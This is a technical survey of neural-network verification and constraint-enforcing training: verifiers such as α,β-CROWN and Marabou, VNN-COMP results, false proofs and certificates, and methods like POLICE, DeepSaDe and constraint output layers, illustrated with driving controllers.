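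The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors. A newer addition discards any portion of a part that cannot contain a violation. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that this cut both problem size and running time by over half on one family of stability proofs for controllers.

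For ReLU networks, splitting on units makes the search complete. Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, a linear program can find the exact maximum on that piece, although there may be too many pieces to check them all.

### Exact search

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, an older automated reasoning tool, can also prove such properties. They look for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetical conditions. Guy Katz and colleagues published one for neural networks, Reluplex, in 2017. It describes a violation of the property as a set of linear equations and inequalities, plus the condition that each unit's output equals relu of its input. The simplex method finds values that satisfy the linear part. Reluplex then repairs the units that break the relu condition, one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only if repeated repairs fail. If every case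 ends in a contradiction, no violation exists.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, adds linear relaxation. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of unit states leads to a contradiction, it records that combination so that the search doesn't try it again.

Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable unit a switch s that must be 0 or 1. With z as the unit's input and v as its output, the conditions are

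v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ z − l(1 − s), v ≤ u·s.

If s = 1, these conditions force v = z, and if s = 0, they force v = 0. A general-purpose optimiser then maximises g. If the optimiser lets s take fractional values, the last two conditions reduce to v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the linear relaxation. The exact and approximate methods therefore start from the same relaxation, and both benefit from tight bounds l and u. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes these bounds itself and passes the rest of the problem to an optimiser.

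Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. One of Reluplex's first tests was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turning to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems, and three tools solved all of them.

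### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a box of inputs is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a counterexample is quick to check. It is among the hardest problems in NP because a ReLU network can encode any instance of 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds.

One such encoding takes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To discourage other values, the network also computes min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ), which takes two ReLU units and is zero only at 0 and 1. For a formula with c clauses, let

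y = 1 − (sum of the clause terms) − c · (sum of the min terms).

Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers y, so y reaches its maximum at a point where all inputs are 0 or 1. At such points, y is 1 if the inputs satisfy the formula and at most 0 otherwise. The one-row constraint y ≤ 0.5 therefore holds for every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm that could decide every such query in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP.

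The result concerns the worst case. The contest includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas in a similar way, with up to 100 variables, and in 2025 three verifiers solved all of them. Some classes of network are also easy for structural reasons:

- If no weight is negative, the output rises with every input. Its maximum over a box is at the top corner, and one evaluation finds it.
- If only the weights after the first hidden layer have to be non-negative, the output is a convex function. A linear program finds its minimum, so lower limits are easy to check, while upper limits remain NP-hard in general.
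- If at most k units are unstable, 2ᵏ linear programs settle the question. This is fast when k is small, whatever the size of the network.
- If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the number of linear pieces grows only polynomially with the number of units. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units, there are at most 500,501 pieces.

The last two cases matter most for driving. A controller that takes only a gap and two speeds has few inputs, and a small enough region makes most units stable.

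### What current verifiers can solve

The annual verification contest, VNN-COMP, provides the best public evidence of what verifiers can do. Its 2026 main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them on a machine with one graphics processor, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six sets of problems.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
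|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (2026) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (2025) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (2026) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small transformers (2025) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs (2025) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 2 |
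| Photographs, VGG-16 (2025) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The overall share depends on which problems were included. Almost a third of the 2026 problems came from sentence classifiers with only 4,000 parameters, which probably raises the share. The organisers of the 100-class set removed problems that CROWN alone could prove, so the 80% for that set is lower than a random choice of images would give. The traffic-sign set is the closest to driving, and there the verifier found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 statements and proved none.

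SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, searches for counterexamples by projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, 27% of the winner's total. Proving true properties is the harder part, and most of the remaining effort in a modern verifier goes into it.

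More time does not always let a verifier decide whether a property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and still left 2,994 undecided.

Contest entrants can also adapt their tools to the published problem sets. A team with a new network may find verification harder, as the Maynooth group did with its LEGO-road network.

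### Why the size limits differ so widely

Published limits on network size range from a few hundred neurons to about a hundred thousand. These figures are for different problems, and the number of neurons often does not determine how hard a problem is.

The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the input region. A collision-avoidance proof covers wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, so many units switch on or off somewhere in the region. With only five inputs, halving every side of the region gives just 32 smaller boxes, so the verifier can keep subdividing. For an image with 3,072 inputs, the same step would give a 925-digit number of boxes. Proofs about images are possible because the regions are tiny, so most units stay on or stay off throughout, and the verifier only has to split the few that switch.

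In 2025 one verifier solved all 100 of the contest's indoor-camera problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. But the regions were tiny, covering camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A car at 36 km/h travels 0.01 millimetres in a microsecond. The table's VGG-16 row calls for similar caution because some of its properties let only a single pixel change.

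Verification also becomes harder over multiple time steps. All the problems in the table involve a single pass through a network. In a closed loop, the set of possible states after one step becomes the input region for the next, so any looseness in the first bound enlarges the second. Suppose x is the distance from a target position, the controller commands a move of u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range has grown to about ±58, although the true range is about ±0.001. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, which makes this stable system look unstable.

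Linear bounds keep the relation u = −x/2 and give the exact answer here. With a real network and a nonlinear vehicle, some error remains at each step. Shen and Chou describe the state by a linear or nearly linear function plus an error interval, and use CROWN to pass that function through the controller, which preserves the control's dependence on the state. They test the method on systems with up to 72 state variables, but note that error can still accumulate over long horizons. Another approach joins copies of the network and the vehicle model into one long network. Fifty steps with a 300-neuron controller then require analyzing at least 15,000 neurons.

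A third option is to prove a single step, showing that from every state in a chosen set, the next state is also in the set. Repeating the argument covers all later steps. One contest benchmark contains 12 problems of this type, with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them in both years. The difficulty is then finding a suitable set, and the proof has to cover all of it instead of a small neighbourhood. For the steering networks that have been verified, the main difficulty is mostly the number of inputs, while for verified motion planners it is often the number of steps.

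### Rounding errors

The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds. In single precision, adding n products can produce an error of roughly n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 positive products that add up to 1.5, the error can reach 0.00009. If the verifier computes an upper bound of 1.49999, the true bound may therefore be above 1.5.

The standard remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up at every operation, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers say that the tool, which finished third in 2026, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't say the same of graphics processors, which provide much of the speed in current tools. Rounding in the car's own code still needs a separate margin.

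Counterexamples have the same weakness. In 2025 the contest organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one strict and one with a tolerance of a millionth, and two of the seven tools swapped ranks between them. The 2026 rules specified which software to use for checking and stopped applying a tolerance to the input region. Widening that region even slightly changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly refuted the widened one.

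### Bugs and false proofs

Ordinary programming errors in a verifier may be a bigger threat to its proofs than rounding. To catch them, the α,β-CROWN team built a set of problems with counterexamples that are hard to find by gradient search. All 50 problems in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any reported proof was wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18.

Contradictions between tools reveal other false proofs. On 200 problems involving photographs in 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 problems had both a reported proof and a counterexample. NNV's entry included a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

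SobolBox samples the input region, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports a property as true if those outputs stay within the limit. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". On the 1,080 sentence-classification problems in 2025, it reported 795 properties as true. According to the complete results of α,β-CROWN, only 433 were true, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong.

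Agate had the most incorrect results in 2026, with 955, which its developer blamed partly on a late bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck had none and finished second, with 3,108 problems solved. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. But a contest record with no incorrect results does not prove that a program is correct. A safety argument would be stronger if it did not depend on trusting a program this complex, whether people or AI wrote it.

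### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, without trusting the tool that found it. When the property is true, a proof certificate also removes the need to trust the verifier, because it records the proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

For the first example, a certificate can be very short. It lists three inequalities that would all have to hold if some x violated the property. Here v₁ and v₂ are the outputs of the two units:

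v₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2, v₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2, v₁ + v₂ > 1.5.

Adding the first two gives v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts the third. The checker only has to confirm that the two lines are valid for x between −1 and 1 and then do the addition, so it needs no search or optimiser.

Harder properties need a tree of such arguments. Each branching point considers two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, and every branch ends in a contradiction. Marabou can produce these trees, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and fill the computer's memory, and the verifier must switch off any speed-up that has no matching proof rule.

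A 2025 paper proposes shrinking the proof by shrinking the network. The tool CORA merges neurons with similar output ranges and adds an interval to the next layer that covers the error from merging. The certificate then shows that the outputs of the smaller network enclose those of the original and that the smaller network satisfies the property. If the smaller network appears to violate the property but the original does not, the method restores some detail and tries again. The method produces a certificate only after a faster run has found the property to be true. The paper does not measure how much the method saves.

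The NeuralSAT team has since published its own method for generating and checking proofs. The tool ACT uses a safeguard that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the actual values fall within the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, but there may still be bugs even if every sampled value falls within them. ACT had ten incorrect or incomplete results in the 2026 contest.

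The contest does not yet require certificates for proofs, but its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. Small controllers are the most promising place to start, since a proof with few splits gives a certificate short enough to store and check.

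## Training that keeps a property true over a whole input region

A verifier can show that a trained network breaks a constraint, but it can't repair the network. Retraining with the counterexample added may remove that violation and create another. Several methods therefore train the network to satisfy the constraint over a whole region. Some restrict the network so that a finite check is enough to prove the constraint there. Others minimise a computed bound that covers the region. Depending on the method, a proof exists at every training step, when training ends, or only after a separate verifier run.

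### Making the network affine on a region

Balestriero and LeCun designed POLICE to make a ReLU network affine on a chosen polytope. The method starts from the polytope's vertices. At each training step, it works through the network one layer at a time:

1. At every vertex, compute the weighted sum that enters each unit.
2. Let the vertices vote. If at least half of them give a unit a positive sum, the unit should be on throughout the region, and otherwise off.
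3. Find the vertex that disagrees most with the vote, and shift the unit's bias (the constant in its sum) just far enough to bring that vertex to zero.
4. Pass the vertices and the ordinary training examples through the corrected layer, and move on to the next.

Gradient descent then updates the weights as usual. After training, the developer adds the final shifts to the biases permanently, which leaves an ordinary ReLU network.

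Agreement at the vertices guarantees agreement across the whole region because the sum entering a first-layer unit is affine in x. If that sum is at least zero at every vertex, it is at least zero throughout the region, so the unit stays on. The first layer's outputs are then affine on the region, so the sums entering the second layer are too, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

### Why the vertices are enough

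Affinity is useful because it reduces a linear output constraint to finitely many checks. Let v₁, …, v_P be the vertices of the region, and suppose that A f(vₚ) ≤ b at each of them. Every x in the region is a weighted average Σ αₚvₚ, with weights αₚ ≥ 0 that add up to 1. Therefore

f(x) = Σ αₚ f(vₚ), because f is affine and the weights add up to 1;

A f(x) = Σ αₚ A f(vₚ) ≤ Σ αₚ b = b, because no weight is negative.

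For a small example, take the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the network

y = 0.5 + relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.25) − relu(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5).

| Vertex | Sum entering unit 1 | After the shift | Sum entering unit 2 | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | −1.5 | −2 |

Two of the three vertices turn unit 1 on, so POLICE raises that unit's bias by 0.25. Two of the three turn unit 2 off, so POLICE lowers that unit's bias by 0.5. On the triangle, the network is now y = 0.5 + x₁ + x₂.

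Suppose the constraint is y ≤ 1.3. The original network satisfied it because unit 1 added at most 0.75 and unit 2 could only lower the output. The affine version gives 1.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the shifts have caused a violation. Further training can restore the constraint. For example, if the output weight of unit 1 falls from 1 to 0.8, the outputs at the vertices are 0.5, 1.3 and 1.3, and the constraint holds on the whole triangle.

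POLICE therefore guarantees that the network is affine on the region at every training step, but it doesn't guarantee any particular inequality. Balestriero and LeCun suggest adding further requirements to the training loss. For a requirement on the slope, a single sampled point is enough, because the slope is the same throughout the region. But a loss term is a soft constraint, so an inequality is proved only once a check shows that the outputs at the region's vertices satisfy it.

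### Limits and costs of POLICE

The network is affine on the region if each unit's pre-activation has the same sign at all vertices, as the layer-by-layer argument shows. POLICE states that this condition is also necessary, but it isn't. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x for every x, so it is affine on the interval from −1 to 1, even though each of its units is on at one end and off at the other.

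The guarantee holds despite the mistake, because it only needs the condition to be sufficient. But POLICE can alter a network that was already affine. In this example each vote is a tie, which counts as "on", so the method raises both biases by 1. On the interval, the network becomes (x + 1) − (1 − x) = 2x, twice as steep as before. The "optimal" in the method's full name, Provably Optimal Linear Constraint Enforcement, is also hard to justify, since Balestriero and LeCun call the majority vote an arbitrary choice.

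In timing tests, training steps with the constraint took 1.4 to 6.6 times as long as steps without it. The finished network takes no longer to run. The region in these tests was a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions, which has only d + 1 vertices for d inputs. Engineers more often state limits as a range for each input, which gives a box with 2^d vertices. A box for a gap and two speeds has 8 vertices, but one for a camera image has far too many to list. Enclosing the box in a simplex avoids listing them but enlarges the region. With ten inputs, a simplex that shares one corner with a cube and encloses it has about 2,800 times the cube's volume.

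When the input region is a box and the earlier layers are affine on it, the sum entering each unit has the form c·x + d. The box formula that CROWN uses gives the exact range of this sum, so a program can find the necessary shift directly, without listing the box's vertices.

The greater drawback is that POLICE makes the network affine over the whole region. If it were applied to the toy car-following controller for every gap from 0 to 150 metres, the controller would have one straight piece instead of three. The method suits regions where a linear response is acceptable, such as a band of very short gaps.

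### Several regions at once

POLICE handles a single region. If two regions share the same pattern of on and off units, the network is also affine everywhere between them, because the inputs that produce a given pattern in a ReLU network form a convex set. A controller required to be affine for gaps of 0–10 metres and 100–150 metres would then be affine from 0 to 150 metres.

mPOLICE, by Ataei and colleagues, gives each region its own pattern. Shifting biases is no longer enough. Take one unit with input wx + b and w > 0, and suppose it must be on for x from 0 to 1 and off for x from 2 to 3. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second b ≤ −3w, which no b satisfies. mPOLICE therefore changes the weights too. It chooses the patterns by a vote or an average over each region's vertices, and flips a few units if two patterns coincide. A small optimisation problem for each layer then finds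 the smallest change to the weights and biases that produces those patterns. Finding the best patterns and weights together is NP-hard, so the method relies on these heuristics.

For the inequalities, mPOLICE adds a penalty at the vertices. In one test, a network learned the sine function while keeping a constant value on one interval and staying at or below −0.5 on another. The measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, so the final network still missed its constraints slightly, and the error outside the two intervals rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072. A developer who needs an inequality to hold exactly can train against a stricter limit and then check the vertices against the actual limit.

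In the first two experiments of Ataei and colleagues, mPOLICE added about 5–25% to training time and nothing to run time. However, the networks were small, and the time for each correction rose steeply with depth. mPOLICE also corrects the network only at intervals, so affinity is guaranteed just after a correction but can lapse before the next one. A final correction at the end of training guarantees it for the finished network.

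### Solving for the last layer

DeepSaDe, the method by Goyal and colleagues that took 28 hours on the household-expenses task, allows the network to be nonlinear inside the region. The input affects the output only through the last layer, which is linear, so gradient descent trains the earlier layers and a constraint solver chooses the last layer's weights.

The solver needs a condition on the last layer that guarantees the constraint for the whole network. DeepSaDe gets one by using interval arithmetic to compute a range for every value that reaches the last layer. These ranges form a second box, the latent box. Every input in the original box produces a point in the latent box, so if the last layer satisfies the constraint throughout the latent box, the network satisfies it for every input in the original box. If a constraint includes an input directly, as in "going out must cost less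 than 5% of income", an extra connection copies that input to the last layer.

Suppose two values h₁ and h₂, each between 0 and 1, reach the last layer, and y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ must not exceed 1.5. The largest possible y is max(w₁, 0) + max(w₂, 0), so the constraint becomes a condition on the weights alone. This condition can be stricter than necessary. If h₁ = relu(x) and h₂ = relu(−x), as in the verification example, weights of 1 would give a maximum output of 1, which is within the limit. But the latent box includes the impossible point where both values are 1 and y would be 2, so the solver must reject those weights, though it could accept 0.75 for each.

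At each training step, the solver searches for new last-layer weights near the old ones, in the gradient descent direction. Every solution must satisfy the domain rules, which are hard constraints. Fitting each training example to within a set error is a soft constraint, and the solver satisfies as many of these as it can. To save time, DeepSaDe first tests a few points along the gradient and calls the full solver only if none of them satisfies the domain rules.

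Gradient descent then updates the earlier layers, which moves the latent box and invalidates the proof. DeepSaDe therefore evaluates and saves the network just before that update, so every saved network has a proof.

Goyal and colleagues tested DeepSaDe on five tasks, using networks with three hidden layers of at most 50 units. All of DeepSaDe's predictions satisfied the constraints. The other network in the table used a penalty, except in the digit task, where it had no constraint.

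| Task | Other network's test predictions that obeyed the rules | Result with DeepSaDe | Result with other network | Training time, DeepSaDe and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household expenses | 93.5% | squared error 38.4 | squared error 30.5 | 28 h, 4 min |
| Loan approval | 100% | 80.0% correct | 80.2% correct | 7 min, 45 s |
| Music genre | 99.97% | 80.1% correct | 82.5% correct | 1.8 h, 2 min |
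| Digits in four images | 88% | 6.6% fully correct | 23.9% fully correct | 63 h, 54 min |
| Order of preference for sushi | 100% | 11.1% fully correct | 4.1% fully correct | 4.9 h, 5 min |

The differences in accuracy on the loan and music tasks are not statistically significant. The digit task shows how much a guarantee can reduce accuracy. On the sushi task, DeepSaDe did better than the penalty network, because a penalty heavy enough to prevent violations overwhelmed the training signal from the data. On the music task, only 0.03% of the penalty network's test predictions broke the rule, but for 42% of the records a verifier found a nearby input that did.

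Goyal and colleagues give the example of a safety rule that a car must stop when an object comes in front of it. They exclude such rules from their tests because detecting the object in the pixels is itself a prediction. Their method can express the rule only if the distance to the object is already an input, as it is for a car-following controller.

### Training on a computed worst case

Certified training uses ordinary gradient descent but penalises a computed bound instead of the outputs at samples. For one row of the constraint, training computes the upper bound U that a verifier would use and adds λ · max(0, U) to the prediction error. Interval arithmetic can supply U, and because it consists of sums, products and maxima, backpropagation can compute the gradient of U with respect to each weight. Once U ≤ 0, the calculation of U proves that this row of the constraint holds over the whole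 input region. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same principle with tighter, linear bounds.

In the network with a narrow bump between its training samples, a penalty at the samples left the bump in place. But the interval bound is 110.5, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 109.5. Penalizing that excess produces a gradient that reduces the large weights creating the bump.

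Most research on certified training concerns image classifiers, with a small box around each training image as the region. Certified training overestimates the worst loss in that box, unlike adversarial training, which underestimates it. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods are based on interval arithmetic. Its loose bounds are less of a problem in training than in verification, because training can change the network until even a loose bound is enough to prove the property.

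That change lowers accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods by automated search. The table compares plain interval training with SABR, a method from 2023. A classification counts as proved if the network provably gives the right answer for every permitted change to the pixels.

| Images | Largest change per pixel | Method | Correct on unaltered images | Proved |
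|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | Interval training | 71.4% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | Interval training | 52.6% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | SABR | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | Interval training | 34.2% | 20.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | SABR | 42.1% | 27.4% |

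Recent methods help when the permitted change is small. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues find that progress has stalled, and every method they tested proves the property for about 35% of the images. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that much of the newer methods' advantage disappears once researchers tune the older ones properly. The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice and tuned the settings on the test images. When they used separate images for tuning on CIFAR-10, the results were worse.

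SABR improves accuracy by computing bounds for only part of the box during training. It uses an adversarial search to find a bad point, then computes bounds for a smaller box around that point, so a low training loss proves nothing about the whole box. MTL-IBP, another leading method, minimises a weighted sum of the bound for the full box and the loss that an adversarial search finds, so a developer looking for a proof would have to examine the bound separately. For both methods, Kaulen and colleagues obtained the final certificates by running α,β-CROWN on the trained networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this took 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 for the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds cut the totals to 208 and 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs.

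Proving the property for only 64% of cases would be a poor safety guarantee for a car. This training is better suited to a controller with a few physical inputs, because its developer can apply the penalty to the full range of gaps and speeds and, where the bound is too loose, divide that range into smaller boxes.

*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces boxes with zonotopes, sets formed by adding line segments in different directions. Unlike a box, a zonotope can represent two values rising and falling together. Training penalises both the prediction error and the size of the output set. It measures size by the lengths of the segments because a zonotope's volume takes too long to compute. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) applies the approach to functions that separate a system's safe states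 from its unsafe ones.

### Training on the exact set of outputs

Computed bounds enclose more than the network can output, so they may rule out good networks. In *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis*, Chung, Dai and colleagues (2021) instead trained on the exact set of outputs, called the reachable set. Their network had two inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs, and the outputs had to stay out of a square. For a ReLU network, the reachable set is a union of polytopes, and a layer with n units can split each polytope into as many as 2ⁿ. The final outputs avoided the square, but training took about five hours, compared with half a second without the constraint, and the squared error rose from 0.0039 to 0.0127.

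In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) describe the whole union of polytopes with one system of linear equations that includes on-off variables, instead of listing each polytope. The size of the system grows only in proportion to the number of units. To guide training, they compute the factor r by which the input region must be scaled for the outputs to just touch the unsafe set. If r = 0.8, the network still reaches the unsafe set after the region shrinks to 80% of its size. If r is above 1, no input in the region leads there.

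Training adjusts the network to increase r. A mixed-integer program computes r exactly but gives no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a relaxed version. Every five steps, an exact program tests whether the reachable set and the unsafe set still overlap. Training stops when this test proves that they don't.

Networks with 240 units took about 48 seconds. The 2021 method needed 27 minutes for 20 units and did not finish in a reasonable time for 30. The comparison starts from networks already trained on the task and measures only how quickly they leave the unsafe set, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lose.

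Chung and Kousik also trained controllers, including one with just three hidden units that had to keep the position and speed of a simple moving object inside a non-convex set. After 625 training steps and 13 seconds, the program proved that every state in the set leads to a state in the set, so the object stays there at all later steps. Success depended heavily on the settings, and training failed with a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser.

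In another experiment, Chung and Kousik planned how a drifting car could slide into a parking space without hitting obstacles. Since the car's equations were unknown, a second network learned to predict its path, and training considered both networks together. Training found a safe plan in 14 seconds. The proof about the two networks is exact and allows for errors in the predicted path, but Chung and Kousik estimated the largest error from samples, so the guarantee for the car still depends on those samples.

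### Retraining on counterexamples

A simpler approach alternates ordinary training and verification. Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, tested it on a household robot whose network rates eight actions from 28 inputs. One rule was that if a child is within 0.6 metres, mopping the floor must score no higher than any of the other seven actions. This is a linear output constraint made up of seven inequalities, one for each comparison.

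After each round of training, a solver looks for up to 50 inputs for which the network's output breaks the rule. The program replaces each of these outputs with the nearest one that obeys the rule, adds the corrected examples and some similar ones to the training data, and trains a new network from scratch. A network is proven to obey the rule only when the solver finds no more counterexamples, so every earlier network is known to break the rule for at least one input.

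For the mopping rule, all 15 combinations of network and learning rate succeeded, after 16 to 65 rounds and between 14 minutes and two and a half hours. The error on test data hardly changed. Results varied far more for a second rule, which compared the network's outputs in two situations. Some networks satisfied it after two rounds, while one needed 136 rounds and 14 hours, and its error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. Zavatteri and colleagues argue that the loop ends with high probability, but they have no strict guarantee. Chung and Kousik compare such methods to whack-a-mole, because correcting one point can create a violation at another.

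### Editing a trained network

If a network works well apart from a few violations, a developer may prefer to change only what is necessary. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) does this for whole polytopes of inputs. It separates the weights that determine where units switch from those that determine the output values, and edits only the latter, so the boundaries between the linear pieces don't move. By the vertex argument, the constraint holds on the region if it holds at the corners of every piece inside it.

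In the paper's example, the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The network is linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so correcting its outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough. POLICE would make the network linear over the whole interval, whereas this repair keeps the two linear pieces. But when a network has many inputs, a region can contain far too many pieces to list.

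Repairing a network on some inputs can also damage its behaviour on others. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) addresses this for ReLU networks by guaranteeing that a repair is correct, small and local. *Patch Synthesis* adds small extra networks, each trained to correct the original near a particular input.

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies, for small networks with one hidden layer, that an edit has removed an unwanted behaviour throughout one input region and preserved a wanted one throughout another. It also computes how far each region can expand before its guarantee fails. For a driving controller, that distance would show how far a sensor reading could stray outside the original range before the guarantee failed.

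## Output layers that cannot leave the allowed set

A constraint layer is a final layer that maps the network's raw output z, whatever its value, to an output y in the allowed set. The proof that y is allowed concerns only this layer, so it holds for every input and every set of weights, as long as the allowed set is not empty. It does not have to be redone when the weights change, and it is as short for a camera network with a hundred million weights as for a toy controller.

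### Clipping and scaling

For a single output with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, clipping is enough:

y = min(max(z, l), u).

If l ≤ u, the result lies between the limits for every z. The retrained toy controller that accelerated at 2.8 m/s² at a gap of 150 metres would accelerate at 2 m/s² instead. Min and max only select one of their arguments, so they add no rounding error and the deployed code enforces the limit exactly.

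The drawback appears in training. When z is outside the band, a small change in z leaves y unchanged, so the gradient is zero and that example has no influence on the weights. Sigmoid scaling avoids the flat parts:

y = l + (u − l) · sig(z), where sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Because sig(z) is strictly between 0 and 1, y is strictly between l and u. For the band from −4 to 2 m/s², y changes by 1.5 per unit of z in the middle. To brake at 3.99 m/s², the network needs z = −6.4, where y changes by only 0.01 per unit, so the network is slow to learn to brake that hard. It cannot brake at exactly 4 m/s², but a designer who needs that can scale to a slightly wider band and then clip to the original one.

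### Weighted averages of allowed points

ConstraintNet, the design by Brosowsky and colleagues that receives a description s of the allowed set as an extra input, extends sigmoid scaling to polytopes. The description can be a list of the coordinates of the polytope's vertices v₁(s), …, v_M(s). The earlier layers produce one number zᵢ for each vertex. The last layer, which has no weights of its own, converts these numbers into shares with the softmax function and averages the vertices:

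pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), y = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ(s).

Suppose the next waypoint must lie in a triangle with vertices (0, 0), (10, −1) and (10, 1), where the first coordinate is metres ahead and the second is metres to the side. Giving the vertices shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, produces the waypoint (5, −0.1).

The proof that y stays inside the allowed set uses the same averaging argument as POLICE, but applies it to the vertices of the allowed set instead of the input region. Every vertex satisfies A vᵢ ≤ b, and y is an average of the vertices weighted by positive shares that add up to 1, so A y ≤ b as well. This holds for any z, so the earlier layers can be any network, whereas POLICE needs an affine one.

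Each share is strictly less than 1, so the output can get arbitrarily close to a vertex but never reach it. The same is true of the rest of the boundary. With only two vertices, l and u, the formula reduces to sigmoid scaling of z₂ − z₁.

The earlier layers need the description s as well as the sensor data. Equal shares of −4 and 2 m/s² give an acceleration of −1 m/s². If the upper limit drops to 0, the same shares give −2, although −1 is still allowed. To output −1 again, the network has to increase the share of the upper limit to 0.75, so it needs the new limit as input. During training, Brosowsky and colleagues therefore pair each example with randomly chosen allowed sets that contain the correct output, so the network learns to give the same output under different constraints. They demonstrate the method on face images, where the predicted eyes must lie above the nose, and propose it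 for a car-following controller.

The number of vertices can be a problem. Limits on the sideways offsets of eight waypoints form a box with 2⁸ = 256 vertices. Because these limits are independent, ConstraintNet can treat each offset as a separate interval with two vertices, which takes 16 shares instead of 256. If a rule links the waypoints, for example by limiting how far the path may shift from one to the next, the offsets can't be treated separately. The software then has to compute the vertices of the whole polytope and recompute them whenever the limits change.

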